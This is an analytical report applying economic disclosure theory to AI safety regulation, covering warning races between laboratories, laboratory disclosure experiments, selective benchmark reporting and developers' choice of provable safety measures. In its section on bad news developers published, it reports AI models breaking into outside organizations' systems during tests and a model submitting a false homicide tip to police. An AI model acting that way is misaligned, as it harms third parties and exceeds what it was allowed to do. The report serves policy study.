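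A regulator would be in the monopolist's position if it could require costly safeguards for approval, wanted developers to spend as much on them as possible, and got no spending when a developer withdrew its model. Suppose a release is worth 80 to a developer. If the developer proves this, the regulator can demand safeguards costing almost 80. If the developer proves only that the release is worth between 50 and 100, the regulator demands safeguards costing 50.

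The evidence here concerns what a developer can afford, which can be hard to separate from how safe it is. A developer that proves it reached a high level of safety cheaply also proves that it could afford a stricter standard.

In another of the paper's examples, one side proposes a policy and the other can veto it. If the vetoing side's ideal policy is 30 and the status quo is 0, it will accept anything up to 60, which is as far from its ideal as the status quo. Once the vetoing side proves that its ideal is 30, the other side proposes 60. A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary safety code might similarly be wary of showing how strict a code it would accept.

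### When rivals see the evidence too

Evidence meant for a regulator may also reach a developer's competitors. Smith thinks the most important question in such cases is whether good news for a firm is good or bad for its rivals. Proof of falling costs might discourage a rival from expanding, so the firm has two reasons to disclose it. Proof of strong demand for a product that both firms make encourages the rival to produce more, so the firm may withhold it.

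*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) applies this question to AI. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic also started a program to help defenders fix them. The chief executive of its competitor OpenAI called the announcement "fear-based marketing". Ding infers from this that a warning about danger can also advertise a technical advance.

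The model reverses the usual problem, because the evidence proves a hazard and not that a system is safe. It has two laboratories, A and B, and runs in this order:

1. Laboratory A evaluates its system. It privately learns whether it has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, whether its research has reached an advanced stage, and what a report would cost to prepare.
2. If it has evidence, A either publishes a warning or stays silent. A warning proves the hazard but reveals nothing directly about A's progress.
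3. If there is a warning, outside defenders take protective measures, such as patching software.
4. Laboratory B sees the warning or the silence, and either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up its research.

A warning gives B a reason to rush and a reason not to. The proven hazard makes rushing riskier, since an accident would hurt B too. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the warning is also evidence that A is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. Ding assumes that B still has a chance of catching up. If A's lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage B.

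Laboratory A loses more from B's pursuit if A has a valuable lead. Let *b* be A's gain from a warning, *x* the probability that B speeds up after one, and *K* A's loss if that happens. A issues a warning if its reporting cost is below *b* − *Kx*. In Ding's numerical example, *K* is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for a less advanced one. With *b* at 4, *x* comes to 0.61, so an advanced laboratory warns if its reporting cost is below 2.18 and a less advanced one if it is below 3.39. At a reporting cost of 3, only the less advanced laboratory would issue a warning, even if both had the same evidence.

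In the example, B speeds up only if it thinks A is at least 60% likely to be advanced, and 70% of laboratories with evidence of a hazard are advanced. If B never responded to warnings, both kinds of laboratory would report equally often, so 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and B would want to speed up. If B always responded, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that only 44% of warnings would come from them, and B would no longer want to speed up. In equilibrium, B speeds up after 61% of warnings, and exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves B indifferent.

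In general, B speeds up after at least some warnings if a laboratory picked at random from those with evidence would be above B's threshold, and never does if it would be below.

A subsidy for reporting raises both the number of warnings and the chance that each one sets off a pursuit. It attracts advanced laboratories disproportionately because fewer of them were reporting before. If B's behavior didn't change, more than 60% of warnings would now come from advanced laboratories, and B would gain by speeding up more often. B therefore does so until enough advanced laboratories stop reporting to bring the share back to 60%. The table uses Ding's numbers and formulas.

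| Subsidy | Projects that issue a warning | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.6% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4.2% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 7.7% | 100% | +0.077 |

In the first three rows, the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at 60%. An official who checked only that published warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of laboratories as before would not notice that the race had sped up. The share stays at exactly 60% only because B has a single threshold. If rivals differ in how much it costs them to speed up, the share rises with the subsidy, but by less than it would if they didn't react.

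Without a subsidy, warnings always reduce accident risk in this model. Laboratory A bears the reporting cost and the loss from pursuit, and its only reward is protection from an accident that would hurt it as well, so it warns only when that protection outweighs the extra danger from B's haste. A subsidy removes this guarantee by paying A to issue warnings that it would otherwise not have thought worthwhile. A moderate subsidy can still help, because A ignores the benefit of its warnings to everyone else.

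When the gain from warning is small, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns. Every laboratory stays silent because it expects B to treat any warning as proof of an advance. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile because less advanced laboratories have more to gain from warning, so B should conclude that a surprise warning came from one of them.

A confidential channel works better than a large subsidy. Ding lets laboratories report privately to defenders, who can then do somewhat less than after a public warning. When this option is added to the subsidy of 3.25, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so privately. The probability of pursuit after a public warning falls from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large.

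Ding chose these figures to illustrate a mechanism. Public records don't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is some evidence that laboratories react to signs of each other's progress. OpenAI has reported starting work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (ICML 2026) also has two competing laboratories, but here one may not believe the other's warning. Each laboratory has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence. Because both fear losing their place in the race, they wait for too high a level of risk before acting, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. A laboratory that shares only its most alarming evidence can make matters worse, because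 its rival suspects it of exaggerating.

In Ding's model, the rival, B, fully believes the hazard is real but may speed up anyway, while in the ICML model a rival suspects manipulation and does nothing. The remedies therefore differ. Ding's confidential channel keeps the evidence from the rival, whereas in the ICML model a warning is most credible when rivals can almost verify the evidence themselves. A laboratory that wants help from defenders may do best to report privately, but one that wants a rival to slow down has to show that rival some evidence.

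A developer may also be unsure which audience it is facing. In *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng describe senders who dislike risk and don't know what the receiver wants. Suppose a developer has a capability score of 90, which an investor would value at 90 and a worried regulator at 10. If it discloses, it could get either valuation. If developers with very high and very low scores all stay silent, both audiences value them at about 50, so silence gives the same average result with less risk. Developers with middling scores face little risk from either audience, so they disclose.

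### Which failures fit a frontier developer best?

Doubt about whether evidence exists looks like the most serious problem for frontier developers, which build the most advanced models. They decide which internal tests to run beyond those required, and they can't prove that they have disclosed them all. Smith considers Dye's model appropriate where disclosure costs little and outsiders can't tell whether managers have verifiable information, as with clinical trials at drug companies. Internal safety tests are similar. Smith is less sure that the model suits earnings forecasts, because a company must know something about its own earnings. A regulator can likewise be sure that a frontier developer has some safety evidence, but not that it has tested for a particular rare failure. If the regulator requires a specific test and can confirm that it took place, the developer can no longer hide a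 bad result by pretending it never ran the test.

Exposure to rivals ranks second. Frontier developers are few and compete closely, and the same test can reveal both a danger and an advance. Ding's model is also the only one of the five main models built for AI developers. Exposure to rivals doesn't rank first because a regulator, unlike the public, can receive evidence in confidence. The problem remains for public warnings and for any developer that doesn't trust the regulator to keep a secret.

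The direct cost of disclosure probably matters less, since an audit may cost only a percent or two of what approval of a frontier model is worth. Cost better explains cases where a company clearly has the information and still withholds it. Smith's examples include firms that black out parts of contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. For AI developers, the equivalent would be evidence that exposes trade secrets or security arrangements, and much of that cost also comes from rivals.

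Limited attention is realistic, since a few officials may face thousands of pages of results. It ranks fourth because a regulator that knows how many results there are can account for seeing only a selection of them, and can ask for specific results.

The model's assumption about bargaining power fits AI regulation least well, because a regulator that publishes its requirements in advance can't raise them for a developer that proves able to do more. The model would be much more relevant if regulators negotiated conditions separately for each release, or raised a standard whenever one developer showed it could exceed the existing one.

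## Do people, firms and AI developers disclose as the theory predicts?

The models above mostly assume that the receiver draws the right conclusion when the sender stays silent. Experimenters can test this directly in a laboratory, because they know what the sender withheld. Outside the laboratory, people usually learn what a company withheld only if a law forces the company to disclose it or someone investigates.

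### Two laboratory experiments

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested a simple version of Grossman and Milgrom's argument. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and must either report it truthfully or leave the report blank. A receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more when the guess is high. Reporting is free and the receiver knows that the sender has seen the number, so neither cost nor doubt about the evidence can explain a blank report. In theory, only a sender with a 1 should be willing to leave one.

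In practice, senders reported favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected from each other. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on how the sender thought receivers would guess, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers guessed too generously when a report was blank, so the theory's assumption that receivers would be skeptical failed.

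Jin and colleagues found this error where receivers got no repeated feedback, which leaves room for hope that people learn. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, gave their receivers plenty of feedback. They recruited 414 students at Columbia and New York University for a game based on Milgrom's model of a salesman who can show only some of his data. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. It holds balls with letters on them, in these proportions:

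| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender sees the urn's color and *N* balls drawn from it, and can show the receiver up to *K* of them. The receiver then estimates how likely the urn is to be red. Senders earn more when that estimate is high, and receivers earn more when it is accurate. Both players know *N* and *K*. Each student played 30 rounds with changing partners, and after every round both players saw the urn's color and all *N* balls. The results below come from the last 15 rounds.

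When senders could show every ball they had, they often hid some. They showed 66% of their balls in the one-ball game and 63% in the three-ball game. The theory, in which they may hide only Ds, predicts at least 78% and 73%. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they showed 95% to 100% of the permitted number and mostly picked their best, so counting blanks would not have revealed that they were leaving out worse balls.

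Receivers only partly accounted for how many balls the sender had to choose from. If a sender has only one ball and it is an A, the chance that the urn is red is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%, and receivers' average guess was also 82%. If the sender has 50 balls, a single A is very weak evidence of a red urn, because even a yellow urn yields at least one A 99.5% of the time. The correct guess would then be about 50% if every sender showed their best ball, but receivers lowered their average guess only to 64%.

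Some of that generosity was justified, because not every sender showed their best ball. Farina and colleagues therefore compared receivers' guesses with the guesses that senders' actual behavior warranted. After a blank report, receivers were too optimistic by about 10 percentage points in the one-ball game and 15 in the three-ball game. After a full but hand-picked report, they were too optimistic by 5 to 12 points. By comparison, if a blank report in the one-ball game always meant a D, the correct guess would be 18%, and a receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would be 32 points too high. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, read the two experiments as evidence that receivers are skeptical, but not skeptical enough.

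The average may combine two kinds of receivers. Farina and colleagues can explain the pattern with a model in which some reason perfectly and the rest take what they see at face value. If regulators differ in the same way, a developer's silence might fool some officials completely and others not at all.

The next table shows how much receivers learned when senders could show three balls. The figures are correlations between receivers' guesses and the urn's true color, so 1 means perfect knowledge and 0 means none.

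| Balls the sender had | Theory | What a perfect reasoner could have learned | What receivers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With 50 balls, senders revealed more information than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues trace this to the 17% of senders who showed their best balls when the urn was red but not when it was yellow. The rules prevented these senders from lying, but they seem to have been unwilling even to mislead. They earned 51 points a round, about a fifth less than the 65 earned by senders who followed the theory. Some employees of AI developers presumably have the same scruples, though whether those affect a safety report depends on who approves it.

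Feedback made receivers more skeptical over the session in many versions, but they were still too optimistic in the second half. One likely reason is that the feedback was hard to interpret. In the urn game, a receiver who guesses 30% and sees a red urn may have guessed well and been unlucky, whereas a receiver in the secret-number game who guesses 3 and learns that the number was 1 has clearly made a mistake.

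Safety has many aspects, and a report that covers only some of them should raise suspicion about the others. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which senders could disclose one attribute or two. When they could disclose two, they disclosed more of their bad news, because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a report that covered only one. The receivers did not become more suspicious. An AI developer might likewise publish a poor result because it overestimates how closely the regulator reads its reports.

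### Salad dressing and unreviewed films

Before 1994, American food companies could choose whether to put nutrition facts on most products. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Alan Mathios, 2000) uses scanner data from New York food stores to compare salad dressings before and after labels became mandatory. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one, and most of the fattier ones did not. After the change, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

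Neither of the two leading explanations for silence fits well. A label is cheap, and shoppers could be sure that a manufacturer knew, or could easily find out, how much fat was in its dressing. The remaining possibility is that shoppers didn't assume the worst about every unlabeled bottle. If they had, they would have learned nothing worse from the labels, and sales of the fattiest dressings should not have fallen.

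The sales figures don't quite prove that shoppers were naive, though. Even if shoppers had correctly judged the *average* unlabeled dressing, they would have underestimated the fat in the fattiest ones, which would then have lost sales once labels set them apart from moderately fatty ones. Showing that shoppers were too trusting would require a fall in the total sales of previously unlabeled dressings. Labels may also have drawn attention to fat among shoppers who hadn't considered it before. The study does show that unraveling stopped well before it reached the fattiest dressings, in a market where disclosure was cheap and credible. Field research on restaurant hygiene grades, which Farina and colleagues cite alongside Mathios, also found more concealment than the theory predicts.

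Film distributors come much closer to full disclosure. They show critics the large majority of major releases in advance, although nothing obliges them to. Everyone knows that the film exists and that a screening costs next to nothing, so distributors have little innocent reason to withhold it. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) examined 856 widely released films and found that those withheld from critics tended to be poor. Yet the withheld films earned 10% to 30% more at the box office than comparable films, and their audiences tended to be disappointed.

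So disclosure was nearly complete even though part of the audience failed to infer from silence that a film was weak. Distributors of other weak films could apparently have gained by withholding them from critics too. They may have expected more skepticism than they would have met, like the senders with two attributes, or they may have wanted to stay on good terms with critics. A high rate of disclosure is therefore poor evidence that the audience is skeptical.

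### What AI developers leave out

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4.

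Testing 27 versions helps partly because one may actually be better and partly through luck. Suppose all 27 are equally good and chance typically moves a score by 10 points (its standard deviation). The highest score will then be about 20 points above the true level on average. A rival that submitted only one model would usually rank lower, even if that model were truly 15 points better.

Each published score was genuine, but readers didn't know how many attempts it was chosen from, so even a perfect reasoner could only have guessed how much to correct for selection. The students in the urn game knew how many balls the sender had, and they still corrected too little.

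The same gap appears in safety testing. A developer can test a model before or after adding safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found that the developers rarely test both versions, use no standard methods, and often report results too vague to inform policy.

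The figures from before and after safeguards are both needed to compare models. Suppose developer A's model gives useful help with 3% of dangerous requests before safeguards and 2% after, while developer B's gives it with 80% before and 2% after. If each developer publishes only the second figure, the models look identical, but a thief who stole them and removed the safeguards would get something far more dangerous from B. Publishing only the first figure would also mislead, because it would hide how well B's safeguards work.

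A skeptical regulator could assume the worst about whichever figure is missing. But developers rarely run both tests, so the figure may not exist, and, as in Dye's model, the regulator can't tell whether the developer is withholding it or never had it.

Some published results are also weaker evidence than they look. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standardized tests of AI systems. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second report to compare it with. Where several organizations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Many reports also omit the settings that another laboratory would need to repeat the test. In results reported by both a developer and an outsider, the outsiders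 supplied 16.6% of this information and the developers none. These figures cover AI testing in general, not just safety, and settings may be missing through carelessness. But a score that nobody can reproduce falls short of hard evidence, because readers have to trust the company about how it obtained the score.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though the drop overstates the change in behavior because the 2025 edition added criteria and several companies. Developers earn no points for silence, yet three rounds of published scores have not started anything like the unraveling that the theory predicts.

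Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used in training, and the effects of their models after release. A developer can't plausibly claim not to know how much computing power it used, so doubt about whether the evidence exists explains little of that secrecy. The potential harm to the developer explains more, since the figure would help rivals, and details of training data could invite lawsuits. Developers may not know the effects of their models after release. It is also unclear how much the audience cares. Customers who choose a model by its price and abilities have no reason to punish a low transparency score, and without some penalty developers have no reason to disclose.

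Incomplete evidence can still be useful to the people who get it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, simulated a market in which participants made decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, over ten rounds. Each time they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Two scores determined a system's quality, one for its accuracy and one for the data behind it. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only the accuracy score, and others, in the market with the most bad systems, saw both.

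Participants who saw neither score delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Seeing only the accuracy score helped participants enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it helped less when bad systems dominated the market. Participants who saw both scores avoided the bad systems but still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything.

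The experimenters, not the sellers, decided which scores to show, so a missing score was not evidence of a bad one. The study therefore can't show whether people would have been suspicious of a seller who hid a score. It does show that receivers can also fail to act on facts that have been disclosed, although the theory assumes that they will.

### Bad news that developers did publish

Developers sometimes publish results that make them look bad. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a review it began in response to an incident at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), none of the affected organizations had noticed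 until Anthropic told them. Anthropic later released a transcript for others to study and said that one model, Claude Mythos 5, still took offensive actions when researchers altered the transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real.

In theory, a company that wants only to look safe will keep bad news quiet if it expects nobody to find out, but will publish it if silence would look worse. Once the public knew about OpenAI's incident, it had reason to wonder about every other developer. By disclosing, Anthropic could at least show that it had searched thoroughly and that, in its assessment, the misbehavior was narrow in scope. Jung and Kwon predicted similar behavior from managers after bad news arrives from elsewhere. Anthropic may also have felt obliged to warn the victims, who could then have gone public themselves. One episode isn't enough to separate these motives, and nobody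 can count the incidents that companies have kept to themselves.

In October 2026 Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes its most awkward case. On July 18 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up in the site's spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic told the police on October 7, two days before it published the report. It also briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies. OpenAI had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior the month before.

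*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained nobody had told them about the incident for months. The delay was 81 days, but most of it was probably not concealment. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the incident. If so, the company knew about it for at most 19 of the 81 days.

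For the rest of that time, the assumption that failed was that the sender knows its own type, which the basic theory hardly discusses. Skepticism can force a developer to disclose what it knows, but not what it has never looked for. Even a careful search finds mainly what it is designed to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, describes a search of recent tests of unreleased models for escapes from the test environment. The search found no case in which a model had compromised an outside system. The false tip was six weeks old by then, but it came from a different kind of exercise.

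### Should regulators be better at this than students?

Regulators have advantages that laboratory subjects lack. They know the field, they can ask questions, and they deal with the same few companies for years. This repeated contact probably matters most. Students in the urn game changed partners constantly, whereas a regulator can keep a file on each company. If a developer published its results on a certain test last year and leaves them out this year, the regulator has good reason to think that the test exists and that the result was disappointing, and can ask about that specific omission.

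Expertise alone is less promising, because knowing how AI systems work is different from knowing how much to discount a selected report. Erlei and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists made better decisions when an AI assistant's advice was certain but failed to adjust properly when it was uncertain. Nobody in that study withheld evidence, so it is only indirect evidence about regulators.

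Regulators also get far less feedback than the students, who learned the truth 30 times in a little over an hour. A regulator might believe that silent developers each have a 3% chance of a serious incident per year when the true figure is 6%. If it watches ten of them for five years, it would expect 1.5 incidents, while the true average is 3. There is still a 42% chance of two incidents or fewer, which would give the regulator no reason to change its mind. It would learn faster from near misses and smaller failures, if developers report them.

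Regulators may also be less skeptical of a developer's report when skepticism would reflect badly on them. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, varied whether a skeptical reading of a message would threaten the receiver's self-image. Receivers were significantly less skeptical when it would, but no more skeptical than usual when a skeptical reading would have flattered them. An official who approved a developer's last model, or whose government has promoted the company, is in a similar position, because doubting the new report also casts doubt on the earlier judgment. Extending a result about students' self-image to an agency's reputation is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that regulators get tougher the longer they deal with a developer.

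Regulators will probably do better than the students when they know that a particular test took place, but there is little reason to expect the same when they don't know what a developer has tested. In August 2026, for example, even an official skilled at drawing inferences from silence could not have learned that way about a form on a Philadelphia police website.

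## Will a developer choose the safety measure it can prove over the better one?

When a regulator is suspicious of developers that disclose nothing, developers have a reason to show the evidence they hold. They also have a reason to prefer measures that produce evidence, even if other measures would make their systems safer. How much safety a developer gives up for proof depends mainly on its own stake.

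Ben-Porath and colleagues analyzed this trade-off for an agent who secretly chooses a project and may then receive hard evidence of its outcome. The agent puts weight α, its own stake, on the true outcome and weight 1 − α on the observer's estimate of it. The paper's examples include a manager concerned about the share price and a politician seeking re-election. Treating the agent as an AI developer and the observer as a regulator is this report's inference.

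In the manager's case, α can be read as the chance that a shareholder can wait to sell until the truth about the company comes out. A manager acting for that shareholder will give the true outcome a weight of α and the market's estimate a weight of 1 − α. Similarly, a developer's own stake (α) is low if it needs approval, funding or contracts long before anyone finds out how safe its system was.

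### A failure the agent can hide

The paper opens with an agent choosing between two projects. One is worth exactly 4, and the other is worth 6 or 0 with equal chance, so it averages 3. The agent cares only about the observer's estimate (α = 0). Evidence of the outcome turns up with probability *q*, whichever project the agent chooses.

The sure project is better, but the agent won't stick to it. If the observer expects the sure project, they estimate 4 when the agent stays silent. An agent who secretly takes the gamble can show a 6 if the gamble succeeds and there is evidence, and can otherwise stay silent and still get 4. The average estimate from gambling is therefore 4 + *q*.

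If *q* is one half or less, the only equilibrium is for the agent to gamble and the observer to expect it, which gives the agent 3 on average. The agent would gladly promise to take the sure project, but nobody could check the promise. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe projects like the sure one as efficient but not "showy" enough.

The more often an agent has evidence, the less it is tempted to gamble. With these numbers, an agent who has evidence 75% of the time gambles only half the time, and one who always has it never gambles. Because of unraveling, an agent known to have evidence can't hide a failure. As long as evidence is equally likely for every project, the agent also always gets at least half of what the best project would bring, and at least 72% if its own stake is 0.2.

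Guttman and Meng (2021), in *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency*, add a later decision about how much to invest. Their manager first picks a safer or a riskier project, as when a carmaker chooses between hybrids and electric vehicles. The manager may then learn how productive the project is before deciding how much to invest. A manager who doesn't learn this has to guess, and a wrong guess loses more money when the project is risky, so the riskier project is worth less on average. Managers under enough pressure from the share price choose it anyway, because it gives them more bad outcomes to hide and more good ones to disclose.

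These managers also spend too much on gathering information. A manager who learns bad news can hide it and appear uninformed, so information is worth more to the manager than to the company. A developer might likewise run more tests than it needs for its own safety decisions, because it can publish the good results and withhold the bad ones.

Making managers care more about the long run never lowers the expected payoff in Guttman and Meng's model, but it can in other settings. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example with three projects, worth 748, 738 and 729 on average, in which the worst equilibrium gets slightly worse as α, the weight on the long run, rises from 1/4 to 1/3. A regulator that slightly raised developers' own stakes would usually expect better choices, but couldn't be certain of them.

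These models assume exact evidence, which real safety tests don't provide. Ben-Porath and colleagues show why this could matter with an example in which an agent chooses between a project worth exactly 2 and a gamble worth 0 or 3. If the observer is sure that the agent chose the project worth 2, and the evidence is even slightly unreliable, the observer will dismiss any result suggesting 3 as an error, so the agent gains nothing by gambling. This result holds only because the observer is completely certain. If every project has the same range of possible outcomes, a little noise in the evidence changes little. A regulator is rarely certain what a safety measure will achieve, so small testing errors probably won't remove the temptation.

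### Two measures that differ only in proof

The paper then drops the assumption that evidence is equally likely for every project. Theorem 6 concerns two projects with the same odds of each outcome, where one is more likely to yield evidence. If the outcome is uncertain and α is below 1, the agent never chooses the less provable project in equilibrium.

For illustration, take two filters that block dangerous requests. Each has an even chance of working, in which case it is worth 6, and is otherwise worth 0. A developer gets proof of the result 80% of the time with filter A and 50% of the time with filter B. Let *s* be the regulator's estimate of a silent developer. Proof of success raises the estimate from *s* to 6, and a developer with proof of failure keeps quiet. Since each filter works half the time, the chance to show proof raises the average estimate by

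0.8 × ½ × (6 − *s*) for filter A, and 0.5 × ½ × (6 − *s*) for filter B.

Filter A brings the larger gain whenever *s* is below 6, and *s* must be below 6 because the regulator knows that filters sometimes fail. Nothing else differs between the filters, so the developer chooses A.

The developer's own stake doesn't affect this comparison because both filters are equally safe. Even a developer with an α of 0.99 has no safety reason to choose B, so its small concern for the regulator's opinion determines its choice.

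Choosing A does no harm when the filters are equally good. But the developer strictly prefers A even then, so it will still choose A when B is somewhat better. For example, if B works 60% of the time and A works 50%, B is worth 3.6 on average and A is worth 3, but a developer whose own stake is 0.2 still always chooses A.

The theorem excludes measures whose outcome is certain. If both filters were worth exactly 4 and the regulator knew it, the regulator would estimate 4 even if the developer disclosed nothing, so proof would not change the estimate.

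A developer may also be able to choose the test itself. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study sellers who don't yet know the quality of what they are selling and can pay for a test to find out. They conclude that when sellers choose the test, pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this amounts to their own model with equally valuable projects. An AI developer that could design its own safety test might similarly choose a pass/fail test, even if a detailed score would give the regulator more information.

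### A better measure that nobody can prove

The largest losses occur when the best measure yields no evidence at all. Consider two measures:

- **F** is worth 4 for certain, and the developer can never prove it. It might be a habit among engineers of raising doubts early.
- **G** is worth 6 or 0 with equal chance, and the developer always gets proof of the result. It might be a new kind of filter that testing shows either to work or to fail.

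F is the first best, because G averages only 3. The regulator knows all of this but can't see which measure the developer chose. Let *s* again be the regulator's estimate of a silent developer.

A developer that chooses F has to stay silent. It gets the true value, 4, weighted by α, and the estimate *s*, weighted by 1 − α:

F pays 4α + (1 − α)*s*.

A developer that chooses G succeeds half the time and shows the proof, so the outcome and the estimate are both 6. The other half of the time the outcome is 0 and the developer stays silent, which leaves it with (1 − α)*s*. On average:

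G pays 3 + ½(1 − α)*s*.

Now suppose the regulator expects developers to choose G. It then takes silence to mean that G failed, so *s* is 0. F yields 4α and G yields 3, so the developer chooses G as expected unless α is above 3/4.

If the regulator instead expects F, it responds to silence with an estimate of 4. The developer's payoff is then 4 from F and 3 + 2(1 − α) = 5 − 2α from G, so it chooses F as expected only if α is at least 1/2.

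Developers therefore choose only G if their own stake is below 1/2 and only F if it is above 3/4. Between those values, they may choose either, depending on what the regulator expects.

| Own stake | F pays, if regulator expects F | G pays, if regulator expects F | F pays, if regulator expects G | G pays, if regulator expects G | Developers choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 3 | only G |
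| 0.4 | 4 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3 | only G |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3 | F or G |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3 | only F |

A developer with a low own stake has two reasons to choose G, depending on the regulator. When the regulator is trusting, the developer can try G and, if it fails, hide the failure and benefit from the regulator's good opinion of F. When the regulator is skeptical, choosing F is less attractive because the regulator can't tell a developer that chose F from one whose G failed. At an own stake of 0.2, this reduces the payoff for choosing F from 4 to 0.8.

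If a regulator treats silence as failure, developers will disclose every successful G, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. The same skepticism makes F unattractive, because the regulator gives no credit for a measure that could never have produced evidence. This did no damage to safety in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, because quality was already fixed.

The regulator expects the developer to choose G, so it isn't fooled. When the developer's own stake is 0.2, its average payoff is 3. It would have been 4 if the regulator had trusted the developer to choose F and the developer had done so. The difference is a loss of safety, which also affects the people an accident would harm.

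In the middle range, the industry can settle on either F or G, depending on expectations. Suppose there are 100 developers, each with an own stake of 0.6. If 60 choose F and 40 choose G, about 20 of the G measures fail, so 80 developers are silent and their average value is 3. At that estimate, F and G give a developer the same payoff, 3.6. If a few more developers choose F, the estimate for silent developers rises, which makes F more attractive and draws in others. If a few more choose G, the opposite happens. At an own stake of 0.7, the tipping point is 20 developers choosing F instead of 60.

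### How bad can it get?

By Theorem 7, when projects differ in how likely they are to yield evidence, the agent's payoff can fall to α times the first best, but no lower. The agent can always choose the best project, and even if the observer thinks it worthless, the agent still gets α times its true value. With an own stake (α) of 0.2, a developer could therefore end up with as little as 20% of the first best, compared with a minimum of 72% when every project is equally likely to yield evidence.

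Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the floor is reachable with a pair of projects like F and G. Suppose success with G is worth only 1.6, so G averages 0.8. If the regulator expects G and takes silence to mean a value of 0, a developer with an own stake of 0.2 gets 0.8 from either measure. The developer then has no reason to switch to F, even though F is worth five times as much as G.

In this extreme case, though, the developer would choose F if the regulator expected it, because silence would earn an estimate of 4 and G could show at most 1.6. The bad outcome persists only because everyone expects it. When success with G is worth 6, a developer with a low stake of its own chooses G whatever the regulator expects. A provable measure is most likely to displace a better one when it has some chance of an impressive result.

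More reliable proof of G's value leads developers to choose G over a wider range of stakes. In the next table, F is still worth 4 and G is still worth 6 or 0, but evidence about G exists only with probability *q*. Developers choose only G when their own stake is below *q*/(1 + *q*) and only F when it is above 1.5 times that figure.

| Chance that evidence about G exists | Only G if own stake is below | Only F if own stake is above |
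|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Better evidence about G makes the bias worse. In the paper's opening example, better evidence removed the bias because it applied to both projects, so the agent could no longer hide bad results. Here it applies only to G, which makes G more rewarding and silence more suspicious. A regulator that helps developers build better tests for measures they can already check could make them even less likely to choose measures they can't check.

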